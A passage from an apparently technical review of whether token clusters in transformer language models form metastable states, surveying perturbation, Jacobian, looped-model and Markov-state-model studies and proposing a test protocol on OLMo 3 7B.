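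| Result | Reading it supports best | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension | Change, not a held configuration | Compares separate passages |
| Steady accuracy of classifiers after the peak | Any of the three | Each layer has its own classifier |
| Hyperbolicity plateau | None | Scores exceed the mathematical limit |
| Middle layers turn tokens by about 26 degrees each | Drift or a shared function | Clusters could turn as a whole |
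| Weakly related updates and inverse depth scaling | A shared function | A smooth path could look similar before training converges |
| Little harm from deleting a middle layer | Any of the three | Measures predictions, not tokens |
| Less harm from swapping than from deleting | A shared function | Layers with unrelated functions could also be easy to swap |
| Predictions narrow from the midpoint | Drift in the second half | Concerns predictions, not groups of tokens |

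## Does the state hold when it is perturbed or when layers are repeated?

In several experiments, a model recovers from a disturbance to one token's vector, but none shows a disturbed cluster of tokens re-forming. In models that apply the same block repeatedly, most tokens settle and stay settled, so their end state looks like a permanent attractor rather than a metastable one.

### What happens to a push by default

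If an experimenter adds a small vector δ to a token's vector x, the skip connection carries δ through the next block, which outputs x + δ + F(x + δ), where F is the update the block computes. If δ hardly changes F's output, the disturbed and undisturbed runs are still about δ apart after that block, and after every later block that responds as little. To bring the token back, the blocks' updates have to change by about −δ in total.

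A growing residual stream can look like recovery from a perturbation. If later blocks make the vector ten times as long without responding to a small perturbation, the angle between the perturbed and unperturbed runs still shrinks about tenfold. Comparing only directions would then wrongly suggest that the token had returned to its original state.

### Moving one activation towards another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, perturbed a token early in the model and measured the effect after the last layer. One of their examples uses the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in".

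They ran the model on both prompts and saved the last token's vector after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each α, they measured the distance d(α) between the last token's final vector in this run and in the undisturbed run.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve of d(α)/d(1) for this pair is flat near A, jumps sharply, and is flat again near B. It would be a straight line if the layers passed on the change in proportion. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable region" for a set of vectors that all lead to nearly the same output.

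Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random weights, the curves were close to straight. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. It stopped getting steeper earlier in training in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. So most of these models learn stable regions, whereas tokens can align even with random weights.

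The regions may separate words more than meanings, though Janiak and colleagues suggest that they correspond to differences in meaning. In their examples, pairs whose curve never had a slope above 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text had nothing in common. Pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After a single layer, a token's vector probably still encodes mostly that token. When Janiak and colleagues made the replacement after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother but still there.

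The displacement can also grow while the curve stays flat, because the curve shows d(α) as a fraction of d(1). Suppose A and B are 10 apart after the first layer and lead to outputs that are 1,000 apart. Moving a fifth of the way from A towards B is a displacement of 2. If d(α)/d(1) is then 0.01, the curve looks flat, but the displacement has grown from 2 to 10.

### Feed-forward blocks and a different kind of plateau

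In GPT-2 large, the plateaus form gradually as each layer flattens the ends of the curve a little and steepens the middle. The number of layers between the replaced vector and the measurement matters most, although early layers have a stronger effect than late ones.

A mild pull at each layer is enough to produce a sharp jump. Suppose a vector lies at position α on the line from A (α = 0) to B (α = 1), and each layer moves it to 3α² − 2α³. A vector that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005 over four layers, while one that starts at 0.7 moves just as quickly towards B. The steepest slope of the final position against the starting position is 1.5 after one layer, about 5 after four and about 58 after ten.

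One way to test which type of block causes the plateaus is to fix a block's output at its average over all values of α, so that it no longer responds to the displacement. In GPT-2 large, doing this to the attention blocks changes the curves little, while doing it to the feed-forward blocks removes the plateaus. The feed-forward blocks' sensitivity to their input also peaks near the jump.

Layer normalisation doesn't seem necessary for the plateaus, because a GPT-2 without it has almost the same ones. But that model started as an ordinary GPT-2 and adapted to the removal through further training, so a model that never had layer normalisation might behave differently.

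These activation plateaus differ from the plateaus that the clustering theory predicts, and a model could have either kind without the other. An activation plateau is a range of α along a line through activation space at one layer. The theory's plateau is a run of layers over which the tokens of a prompt keep their grouping.

The experiment also limits the effect attention can have. Under a causal mask, earlier tokens can't attend to the last one, so moving the last token leaves the others unchanged. Attention can change only the information the last token receives from them. The small effect of the attention blocks is therefore weak evidence against the idea that attention holds clusters together.

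Still, the result shows that feed-forward blocks can pull a displaced vector back, at least relative to the distance between alternatives. If a trained model's clusters do persist after a perturbation, these blocks, which the idealised theory omits, might be the reason.

### Teleporting a token

Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery across layers more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They projected the last token's path onto the two directions along which it varies most and laid a grid of typically ten by ten points over this plane. They then moved the residual stream to each grid point at a chosen layer and followed it through the next 12 sublayers, or about six layers.

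Tokens moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well. Tokens moved at layer 0 often ended up far from the undisturbed path. Those moved at layer 31 recovered even less well, which is unsurprising because the model has only 32 layers and the tokens had almost no chance to return.

This is the closest existing test of a perturbation in the middle of an ordinary language model, but it used only one prompt. Teleporting is also a large and unnatural change, because it sets everything outside the two chosen directions to its average, and Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that it captures how the model responds to subtle changes. They examined only the last token, so they can't say whether a displaced token would rejoin its cluster.

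### How small pushes grow and shrink

For very small perturbations, one can calculate the response without rerunning the model. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that maps a tiny change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of the whole stack.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In Llama, the product of the Jacobians over all layers has an effective rank of 6.7 (using squared singular values) out of 4,096 directions, and in Gemma it has an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank falls from about 326 with random weights to about 42 after training, so training causes much of the narrowing.

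They conclude that only about seven directions survive in Llama. But effective rank measures only how much each direction is stretched relative to the others. If a stack of layers stretched seven directions a thousandfold and doubled the other 4,089, its effective rank would be about 7.2, even though every displacement had grown. A low effective rank therefore shows that a few directions come to dominate, but not whether displacements in the other directions shrink.

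Eigenvalues alone are a poor guide to whether a push fades within a few layers. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17–30% of them are larger than 1 in absolute value, which fits the better recovery from teleporting in the middle layers. But the layers are strongly non-normal, meaning roughly that one direction can feed into another. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has no eigenvalue above 0.5, yet it turns a push of length 1 along the second axis into one of length about 10. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normality from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

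Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch small displacements more, but the directions that neighbouring layers stretch become less aligned, which limits how far the stretching can build up. A push along one direction would grow 1,024-fold if ten layers all doubled that direction, but would only double if each layer doubled a different direction at right angles to the others. Farid also points out that with 6 to about 100 layers, notions such as "attractor" need finite-time versions. For example, a push that would fade over a thousand layers has barely faded by layer 32.

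### Lines of thought

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked tokens through the 24-layer GPT-2 medium without perturbing them. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and recorded the last token's vector after each layer. The paths form a bundle around their average path. About 256 of the 1,024 dimensions are enough to recover most of the model's predictions, although the relevant directions rotate from layer to layer.

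They describe the bundle with a linear map, which rotates and stretches the whole cloud between two layers, plus a random term. The randomness stands for whatever the linear map misses, since the model itself is deterministic. At layer t, the random term has a variance of about

0.64 e^(0.18t)

in each coordinate. Over 20 layers this variance grows about 37-fold, so the typical deviation grows about sixfold. The paths therefore spread in absolute terms. That isn't a response to a push, because the prompts differ from the start, and the angles between the vectors may grow much less if the vectors also lengthen.

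*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) also uses linear maps, fitting one to each topic's layer-to-layer changes. A linear map can't have several isolated fixed points, because if it fixes two points, it also fixes every point on the line through them. Even a very good fit would therefore not tell us whether tokens have distinct states to settle into.

Sarfati and colleagues' most useful result for the question of metastability is a control in which they replaced the weights of layers 13 to 24 with random ones. In these layers, the tokens only wandered around their positions at layer 12. Because the random layers barely move the tokens, measures of the token cloud could easily show a long plateau there, with a clear beginning and lasting cluster membership. In the fully untrained model, the tokens moved along nearly parallel lines and kept their neighbours. Groups of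 tokens can therefore persist without training or any force that holds them together.

### Repeating the same block

Looped models repeat a block or a short stack of layers with the same weights. ALBERT is an early example, and newer models can often run for more passes than they did in training. Because each pass uses the same weights, one can check whether a state is a fixed point, meaning that another pass leaves it unchanged. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes attractors as regions towards which the model's internal representations evolve, with fixed points as an important case.

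Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on school mathematics problems. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop all settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

Tokens can keep moving after a model has settled. If the loop contains four layers, each layer has its own fixed point, and the tokens follow the same closed path on every pass. Neighbouring layers then differ even though the state repeats exactly, so checking whether the model has settled requires comparing each layer with itself on the next pass.

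Small steps do not prove that a model has settled. In Ouro, the change from one pass to the next becomes small. If the step at pass r had length 1/r, the step at pass 128 would be shorter than 0.01, but the token could still travel a distance of 2.3 between passes 128 and 1,280. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents models that repeat their refinement step until the change is small and then produce an output. Such a rule would also stop in a metastable state, because a metastable state by definition changes little for a long time.

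### What holds a looped model in place?

All three models that settle use input injection, which feeds the original prompt back in at every pass. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes such "recall" networks from autonomous ones, whose next state depends only on the current state. The clustering theory describes an autonomous system, and ALBERT's repeated layer is also autonomous.

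Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models to separate the effects of design from those of training. None of the designs was stable without input injection, and most settled once it was added, although Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers stayed unstable. The Pre-LN design without injection seemed to converge by cosine similarity, but only because the residual stream grew without limit and the updates could no longer change its direction.

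They explain part of this by writing one pass as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R,

where e is the injected input and R collects the nonlinear effects. Without injection, A is the identity, so the linear part preserves a displacement at full size. In three converted models, the spectral radius of A is between 0.45 and 0.52. Left to itself, the linear part would eventually halve a displacement at about every pass and leave roughly a thousandth of it after ten. The nonlinear part can change this, and the formula doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the stream itself.

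Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae-style models in which they set A to a single number. They trained the models with at most 16 passes and tested them with up to 128. With A at 0.25, the model stayed stable and its predictions did not deteriorate, but with A at 1, the residual stream kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained depth.

Input injection can preserve clusters without any attraction between tokens. Suppose there is no attention and each pass computes x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + e, where e is the token's injected vector. Each token then settles at 2e and returns there after any perturbation. If the injected vectors form two clusters, the settled tokens form the same two clusters for as long as the loop runs. All the measures would be flat and the clusters would pass a perturbation test, even though only the injected input holds the tokens in place.

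### Do tokens wait somewhere before they settle?

A metastable state in a looped model would appear as a long stay in one place followed by a move to another. Blayney and colleagues didn't look for this directly, but their classification of tokens is relevant. They counted a token as settled if its cosine similarity to its final vector was at least 0.95 on at least 90% of the passes. A token would fail this test if it was more than about 18 degrees from its final direction on more than about 13 of the 128 passes.

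In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens failed, or 0.14% after a long system prompt that gave the model a persona. In the converted Llama, the share rounded to zero. Long stays followed by a clear change of direction must therefore be very rare within 128 passes. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact shares depend on thresholds they chose by eye. The test would also miss smaller moves and any that come after 128 passes.

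Most of the exceptions with the persona prompt were orbits, in which a token's vector keeps circling. Others were "sliders", which keep drifting in one direction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, had already described both. It also reports that the same fixed points, orbits and drifts appear when the loop starts from different random states. Changing the starting state is a much larger disturbance than a small push, so this result is strong evidence that Huginn's tokens return. It also suggests that the prompt largely determines where each token ends up, whereas in the clustering theory the grouping depends on where the tokens start.

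*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones, and that a token's position has a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of passes it takes to settle. One might expect earlier tokens to settle first from the theory of causal attention, in which each token follows the earlier ones.

### Slow returns

The most precise perturbation test was done on models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied two of these models, FPRM and HRM, whose states oscillate as they approach a solution. FPRM's state flips from side to side, while HRM's spirals inwards.

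Park and Rusch took states already close to a fixed point and separated the slowest oscillation from the rest of the displacement from that point. They left the oscillation as it was, halved it or removed it, and then let the model continue running without further changes. The disturbed states followed the path Park and Rusch had calculated in advance from the Jacobian at the fixed point. Removing the oscillation made the rest of the state settle sooner and did not change the answer.

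If the oscillation shrinks by a factor r at each pass, the time it needs to fall to a fraction δ of its size is

ln(1/δ) / (−ln r).

If each pass multiplies a perturbation by r, the perturbation takes about 44 passes to fall to 1% of its original size at r = 0.9 and about 458 at r = 0.99. A state can therefore be attracting even if returning to it takes more passes than anyone runs. Oscillation can sometimes be useful, since FPRM did worse when Park and Rusch suppressed it before the answer had stabilised.

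These results hold close to a fixed point, and we can learn little from them about how the state gets there. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) finds that networks with the same architecture can lose their resting state in different ways as an external field increases. In some networks the state begins to rotate, while in others a stable fixed point meets an unstable one and both vanish, which is called a fold.

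A fold bifurcation could produce a stage that looks metastable, because a system just past the bifurcation typically lingers where the fixed point used to be. In the simplest example, x(t+1) = x(t) + ε + x(t)², passing that point takes about π/√ε steps, or 314 for ε = 0.0001. The stay is long and temporary, as metastability requires, but a forward push shortens it because nothing pulls the state back.

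## Which tests would separate a metastable state from an artefact?

Researchers who simulate molecules have worked on a similar problem since the late 1990s. A protein can hold one shape for a long time before it folds into another, and the researchers have to decide from recorded trajectories which shapes count as metastable states. Their standard tests assume that the rule of motion stays fixed, so only some of them apply to a language model.

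### Markov state models

Koltai, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal data-driven estimation of generalized Markov state models for non-equilibrium dynamics*, describe metastable sets as regions where a typical path stays much longer than it needs to cross into another such region. The usual way to find them is a Markov state model, which Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, explain for beginners. The analyst sorts the molecule's shapes into groups, picks a lag time τ, and counts how often a molecule in group i is in group j a time τ later. These frequencies form a transition matrix T. Each eigenvalue λ of T below 1 gives an implied time-scale,

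t = −τ / ln λ,

which is roughly how long the system takes to forget where it started.

Koltai and colleagues work this out for a particle moving under random jolts in a landscape with two hollows. After a lag of 10, the particle is in the same hollow with probability 0.943 and in the other with probability 0.057. The second eigenvalue is 0.886, which implies a time-scale of about 82. The next slowest process has a time-scale of only 0.35. The hollows are identified as metastable because these two time-scales differ by a factor of more than 200.

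The calculation is only valid if the current group is all one needs to predict the next one. In that case, n steps of the model must agree with a direct count over the longer time:

T(τ)ⁿ = T(nτ).

The Chapman-Kolmogorov check tests whether the transition matrix estimated at one lag, raised to the power n, matches the matrix estimated at n times that lag. If it does, the implied timescales stay the same whatever lag the analyst chooses, as *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) shows. Constant timescales don't guarantee that the check passes, because the eigenvectors must stay the same too. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) therefore runs the full check as well.

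The check can catch labelling errors. Suppose tokens belong to two equal groups and never leave them, but a clustering algorithm mislabels each token at random in 10% of the layers. Labels at neighbouring layers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The second eigenvalue is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which implies a time-scale of 2.2 layers. Over ten layers the model predicts 51% agreement, but the labels still agree 82% of the time. The model fails the check because the groups are permanent and only the labels change. Some of the short cluster lifespans in *Part 1* could come from labelling errors like these.

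Real models fail the check too. *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023) sorts the shapes of the small protein HP35 into twelve states. In one version of the model, the folded states pass perfectly, but the main unfolded states match only qualitatively.

Experts disagree about how much weight to give these tests. In the collection by Zuckerman and colleagues, Bowman uses implied time-scales mostly to rule out very bad models and relies on comparisons with laboratory measurements. Giangreco and Caflisch warn that fine groups leave too few transitions to count, while coarse groups blur the local motion. They add that a model built from too short a simulation only redescribes the data. A single prompt is a very short simulation, because each token passes through each layer once.

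### One name for several brain measures

Neuroscientists use "metastability" for several different measurements. *Metastability demystified* (Hancock, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) explains that a thorough test would require a map of everything that attracts or repels the brain's activity. Researchers can rarely make such a map from recordings, so they use indirect signs.

Hancock and colleagues review four signs of metastability in brain activity. The most common measure treats brain regions as oscillators, calculates how synchronised they are at each moment, and takes the standard deviation of this synchrony over time. The other three track variation in the overall strength of correlation between regions, in how far a burst of activity spreads, and in how each region aligns with the rest. Hancock and colleagues call such signs "necessary, but not sufficient", because noise that pushes a system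 between stable states can produce the same variation.

The results are hard to combine even when studies use the same measure. Using the first measure, one study found higher values in Alzheimer's patients than in people with mild cognitive impairment, while another found lower values.

For all four signs, greater variability is evidence of metastability, whereas studies of transformers look for a run of layers over which the curve stays flat. "More metastable" could therefore describe opposite curves in the two fields.

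Definitions of metastability also differ. Hancock and colleagues require regions that attract the system from some directions and repel it in others, so that it lingers and then leaves without needing noise to push it out. The clustering theory fits this fairly well, because tokens fall into clusters while the clusters slowly approach one another. But Hancock and colleagues also expect patterns to recur, and in the theory merged tokens never separate. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023) defines a metastable regime more loosely, as any long-lived but transient period with its own dynamical properties. The layers between the growth and shrinkage of a massive activation might meet that definition even without clusters.

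### When every layer has its own rule

The equation T(τ)ⁿ = T(nτ) assumes one transition matrix for all steps, so it doesn't apply to a model whose layers differ. ALBERT repeats its layer, but even there a token's motion depends on the positions of the other tokens, which change with depth. Koltai and colleagues point out that implied time-scales lose their usual meaning when the transition rule changes over time, and propose coherent sets as a replacement.

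A coherent set is a pair of regions, one at the start and one at the end, where almost everything that starts in the first finishes in the second, and almost everything in the second came from the first. For token clusters, the forward share is the fraction of the starting cluster's tokens that finish in the final cluster, and the backward share is the fraction of the final cluster's tokens that came from the starting one. If a small cluster joins a much larger one, all its tokens arrive together, so the forward share is 1. But those tokens make up little of the combined cluster, so the backward share is low and the small cluster has not survived.

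Koltai and colleagues test the idea on three hollows that slide sideways until the first reaches the second's starting position and the second reaches the third's. No fixed region would count as metastable, but particles stay in their moving hollows with probabilities of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.70, and the method finds three coherent sets. When particles start only in the two outer hollows, it finds two. The result depends on the starting positions, so researchers studying language models should expect it to depend on the prompts.

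*Deeptime* (2021), a software library, includes several methods that allow the rule to change, and treats metastable sets as a special case of coherent sets. A test for coherence can therefore show that clusters persist, but a separate test is needed to show that something holds them together.

A form of the Chapman-Kolmogorov check also applies. The transition matrix for layers 10 to 15, multiplied by the one for layers 15 to 20, should reproduce the one for layers 10 to 20. The check needs many tokens, but clusters from different prompts aren't the same states, so one would probably have to pool pairs of tokens across prompts and record only whether each pair shares a cluster.

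The length of time spent in each state is a less useful test. Hancock and colleagues report that these times tend to follow an exponential distribution when noise drives the switching, and often a gamma distribution in simulations of metastable systems, though they consider the link unsettled. An ordinary language model also passes through its layers only once, so there are hardly any stays to measure.

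### Five explanations of one plateau

A flat run of layers has at least four explanations besides a metastable state. The table gives the predictions that follow from each.

| Explanation | Similarity between distant layers | Cluster membership | Plateau after dropping the first token | Return after a small push | Sharp exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metastable state | High, or falling slowly as clusters approach | Far above chance throughout | Remains | Yes, to the cluster | Yes |
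| Steady drift | Fades with distance | Falls gradually towards chance | Remains | Not predicted | No |
| Completed collapse | High, but based on tiny differences | Meaningless, since only one cluster exists | Remains | Yes, to the single point | No |
| Single dominant token | High until the token is dropped | No lasting groups among the other tokens | Disappears | Not predicted | Yes, when the long vector shrinks |
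| Grouping imposed by the algorithm | No fixed prediction | No better than in a cloud without clusters | Remains | Not predicted | Moves with the algorithm's settings |

No single test is enough to identify a metastable state. Collapsed tokens would also pass the push test, and a dominant token can also produce a sharp exit. Several explanations may be true at once, for instance if a massive activation hides real clusters.

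### Null models for each rival

Untrained weights are an established control. *transformers resist their own architecture* rescales them to the norms of the trained weights, which is better than using default random values. Because random weights often make tokens merge, this control mainly tests for completed collapse. If an untrained model passes a plateau test, the test may be counting merged tokens. The control can't rule out metastability, though, because the theory derives metastable clusters from the architecture, so they could exist before training.

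Running the clustering algorithm on random clouds with the same covariance as the real tokens tests whether the algorithm imposes the groups. The simplest version draws new Gaussian vectors at each layer and runs HDBSCAN on them, but these vectors have no continuity between layers. A stricter version, proposed here, replaces the real tokens with phantom tokens. Each phantom is a weighted sum of all the real tokens, with the same weights at every layer. If the weights form a random rotation that leaves the average token unchanged, the phantom cloud has exactly the same covariance, effective rank and ordinary CKA between any two layers as the real cloud. But where the real tokens form two tight clusters, the phantoms are spread continuously. A plateau in effective rank or CKA would look identical in both clouds, so only the grouping can distinguish the real cloud from the phantom one. The analyst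 has to drop tokens with unusually large norms first, or they would contribute heavily to every phantom.

Shuffling the cluster labels shows how much two groupings would overlap by chance. This standard statistical method tests for an algorithm that draws new groups at each layer, and for drift that has already mixed the clusters.

The last null model, which is also a proposal in this form, tests for steady drift along the skip connection. It starts from the real vectors at the plateau's first layer. At each later layer, it adds a random vector to every token, with the same length as the model's real update.

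Suppose each layer turns every token by 26 degrees, the reference value Liu and colleagues used for Pythia, and the tokens turn in unrelated directions. The similarity between two tokens then shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per layer, so an internal similarity of 0.95 within a cluster falls to about 0.33 after five layers. But tokens from clusters that began at right angles still have a similarity near 0, so an algorithm could easily recover the original groups. Since membership can last a long time even when nothing holds a cluster together, the better sign that something does is that the cluster stays tighter than in this null model.

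Even that isn't conclusive, because the grouping also survives without any attraction if a layer adds the same vector to every token. A stricter version of the test would add the average real update to every token and randomise only the rest of each token's update.

### Correcting membership for chance

*Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) gives a general recipe for correcting any measure of agreement:

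(observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance).

The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of tokens belong together. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains that the chance level is usually calculated by shuffling the tokens while keeping the number and sizes of the clusters fixed.

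Take ten tokens that form two clusters of five at layer 10. By layer 20, one token from each cluster has traded places. There are 45 pairs of tokens, and at each layer 20 of them share a cluster. Only 12 pairs share a cluster at both layers. Shuffling would give 20 × 20/45, or about 8.9, and the maximum is 20, so the index is

(12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

Eight of the ten tokens stayed in the same cluster, but the chance-corrected score is low because two clusters of five tokens would overlap considerably by chance.

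With two clusters of 50 tokens each, the index is 0.64 if the clusters swap 5 tokens and −0.01 if they swap 25. The Jaccard tracker in *Part 1* would miss such a swap.

*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) considers other definitions of chance, such as fixing only the number of clusters. For plateaus, fixing the cluster sizes too seems best, since groupings with uneven clusters agree on many pairs by chance. For example, two unrelated groupings of 100 tokens into clusters of 90 and 10 agree on about 70% of pairs.

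The correction does not account for repeated words. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured the share of a token's nearest neighbours that were the same word. In its most varied sets of words, that share was still about 0.2–0.4 in the final layers, roughly a thousand times the chance level. Two copies of "the" might therefore stay together through a whole model because they are the same word.

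### A proposed experiment

HDBSCAN, the adjusted Rand index, label shuffling and untrained controls are established methods. The phantom cloud, the random skip path, the pass thresholds and the way the experiment combines them are proposals, and other thresholds could also be reasonable.

OLMo 3 7B, which has open weights and 32 layers, is a suitable model. The experimenter collects 200 passages of 512 tokens, 40 each from encyclopaedia articles, fiction, news, computer code and mathematics. The experimenter uses ten of each kind to choose the clustering settings and leaves the other 150 unread until the settings and pass marks are final.

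The model processes every passage in full, but the analysis drops any token whose vector is more than ten times the median length at any layer. It also keeps only one occurrence of each word and scales the remaining vectors to equal length. HDBSCAN uses a minimum cluster size of 5 and is allowed to return a single cluster. Each noise token counts as its own cluster.

The analysis starts a run at every possible layer and extends it for as long as the adjusted Rand index with that first layer stays at 0.6 or more. It keeps the longest run, then repeats the same search on 100 phantom clouds and 100 random skip paths per passage so that the comparison is fair.

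| Question | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Do the clusters form inside the model? | Index between the run's first layer and the input vectors below 0.3 |
| Are there several? | At least two clusters with 5% of the tokens each, and an average similarity over all pairs below 0.9 |
| Do they last? | Run at least three times as long as formation, and longer than 95% of the runs in each null model |
| Does something hold them? | After five layers, at most half of a push remains, and clustered tokens return more than unclustered ones |
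| Are they released? | Within three layers, a large cluster's forward or backward share falls from at least 0.8 to at most 0.6 |

These marks require the clusters to form by about layer 7, because the clusters must form, persist and then leave the metastable state within the model's 32 layers.

In the push test, the experimenter picks 20 clustered tokens a quarter of the way into the run and turns them, one token per trial, away from the centre of their cluster by 2, 5 or 10 degrees. The experimenter does the same with 20 unclustered tokens, turning each away from the centre of the nearest cluster. The test needs several sizes of push because the response can change abruptly with size, as it did in the GPT-2 large experiments in *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*.

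The fraction of the push that remains is the token's extra angle from the centre, divided by the extra angle it would have if the skip connection had carried the push along unchanged. Dividing by this corrects for growth in the residual stream, which can shrink the angle even when the token isn't recovering. Unclustered tokens are needed for comparison because feed-forward blocks may pull back any displaced vector, clustered or not.

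The experimenter should first test the procedure on a case where the answer is known, such as Karagodin and colleagues' simulation of 200 tokens that form seven long-lived clusters. If the procedure misses those clusters, a negative result for OLMo is little evidence against metastability. Running the same analysis on untrained OLMo weights would show whether any effect depends on training, and running it on a second model, such as Qwen3-4B, would show whether the effect is specific to OLMo.

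If at least 75 of the 150 passages show all five marks, that is good evidence for metastability in this model. If most show every mark except the exit, the clusters persist, but the model may have too few layers for the exit to occur, so the result doesn't settle whether they are metastable.

The results would count against metastability if fewer than 15 passages met both thresholds, for how long clusters last and how well they hold together. This could happen even if clusters lasted in every passage, because their displaced tokens might return no better than unclustered ones. The clusters would then be real and persistent, but there would be no evidence that anything holds them in place.
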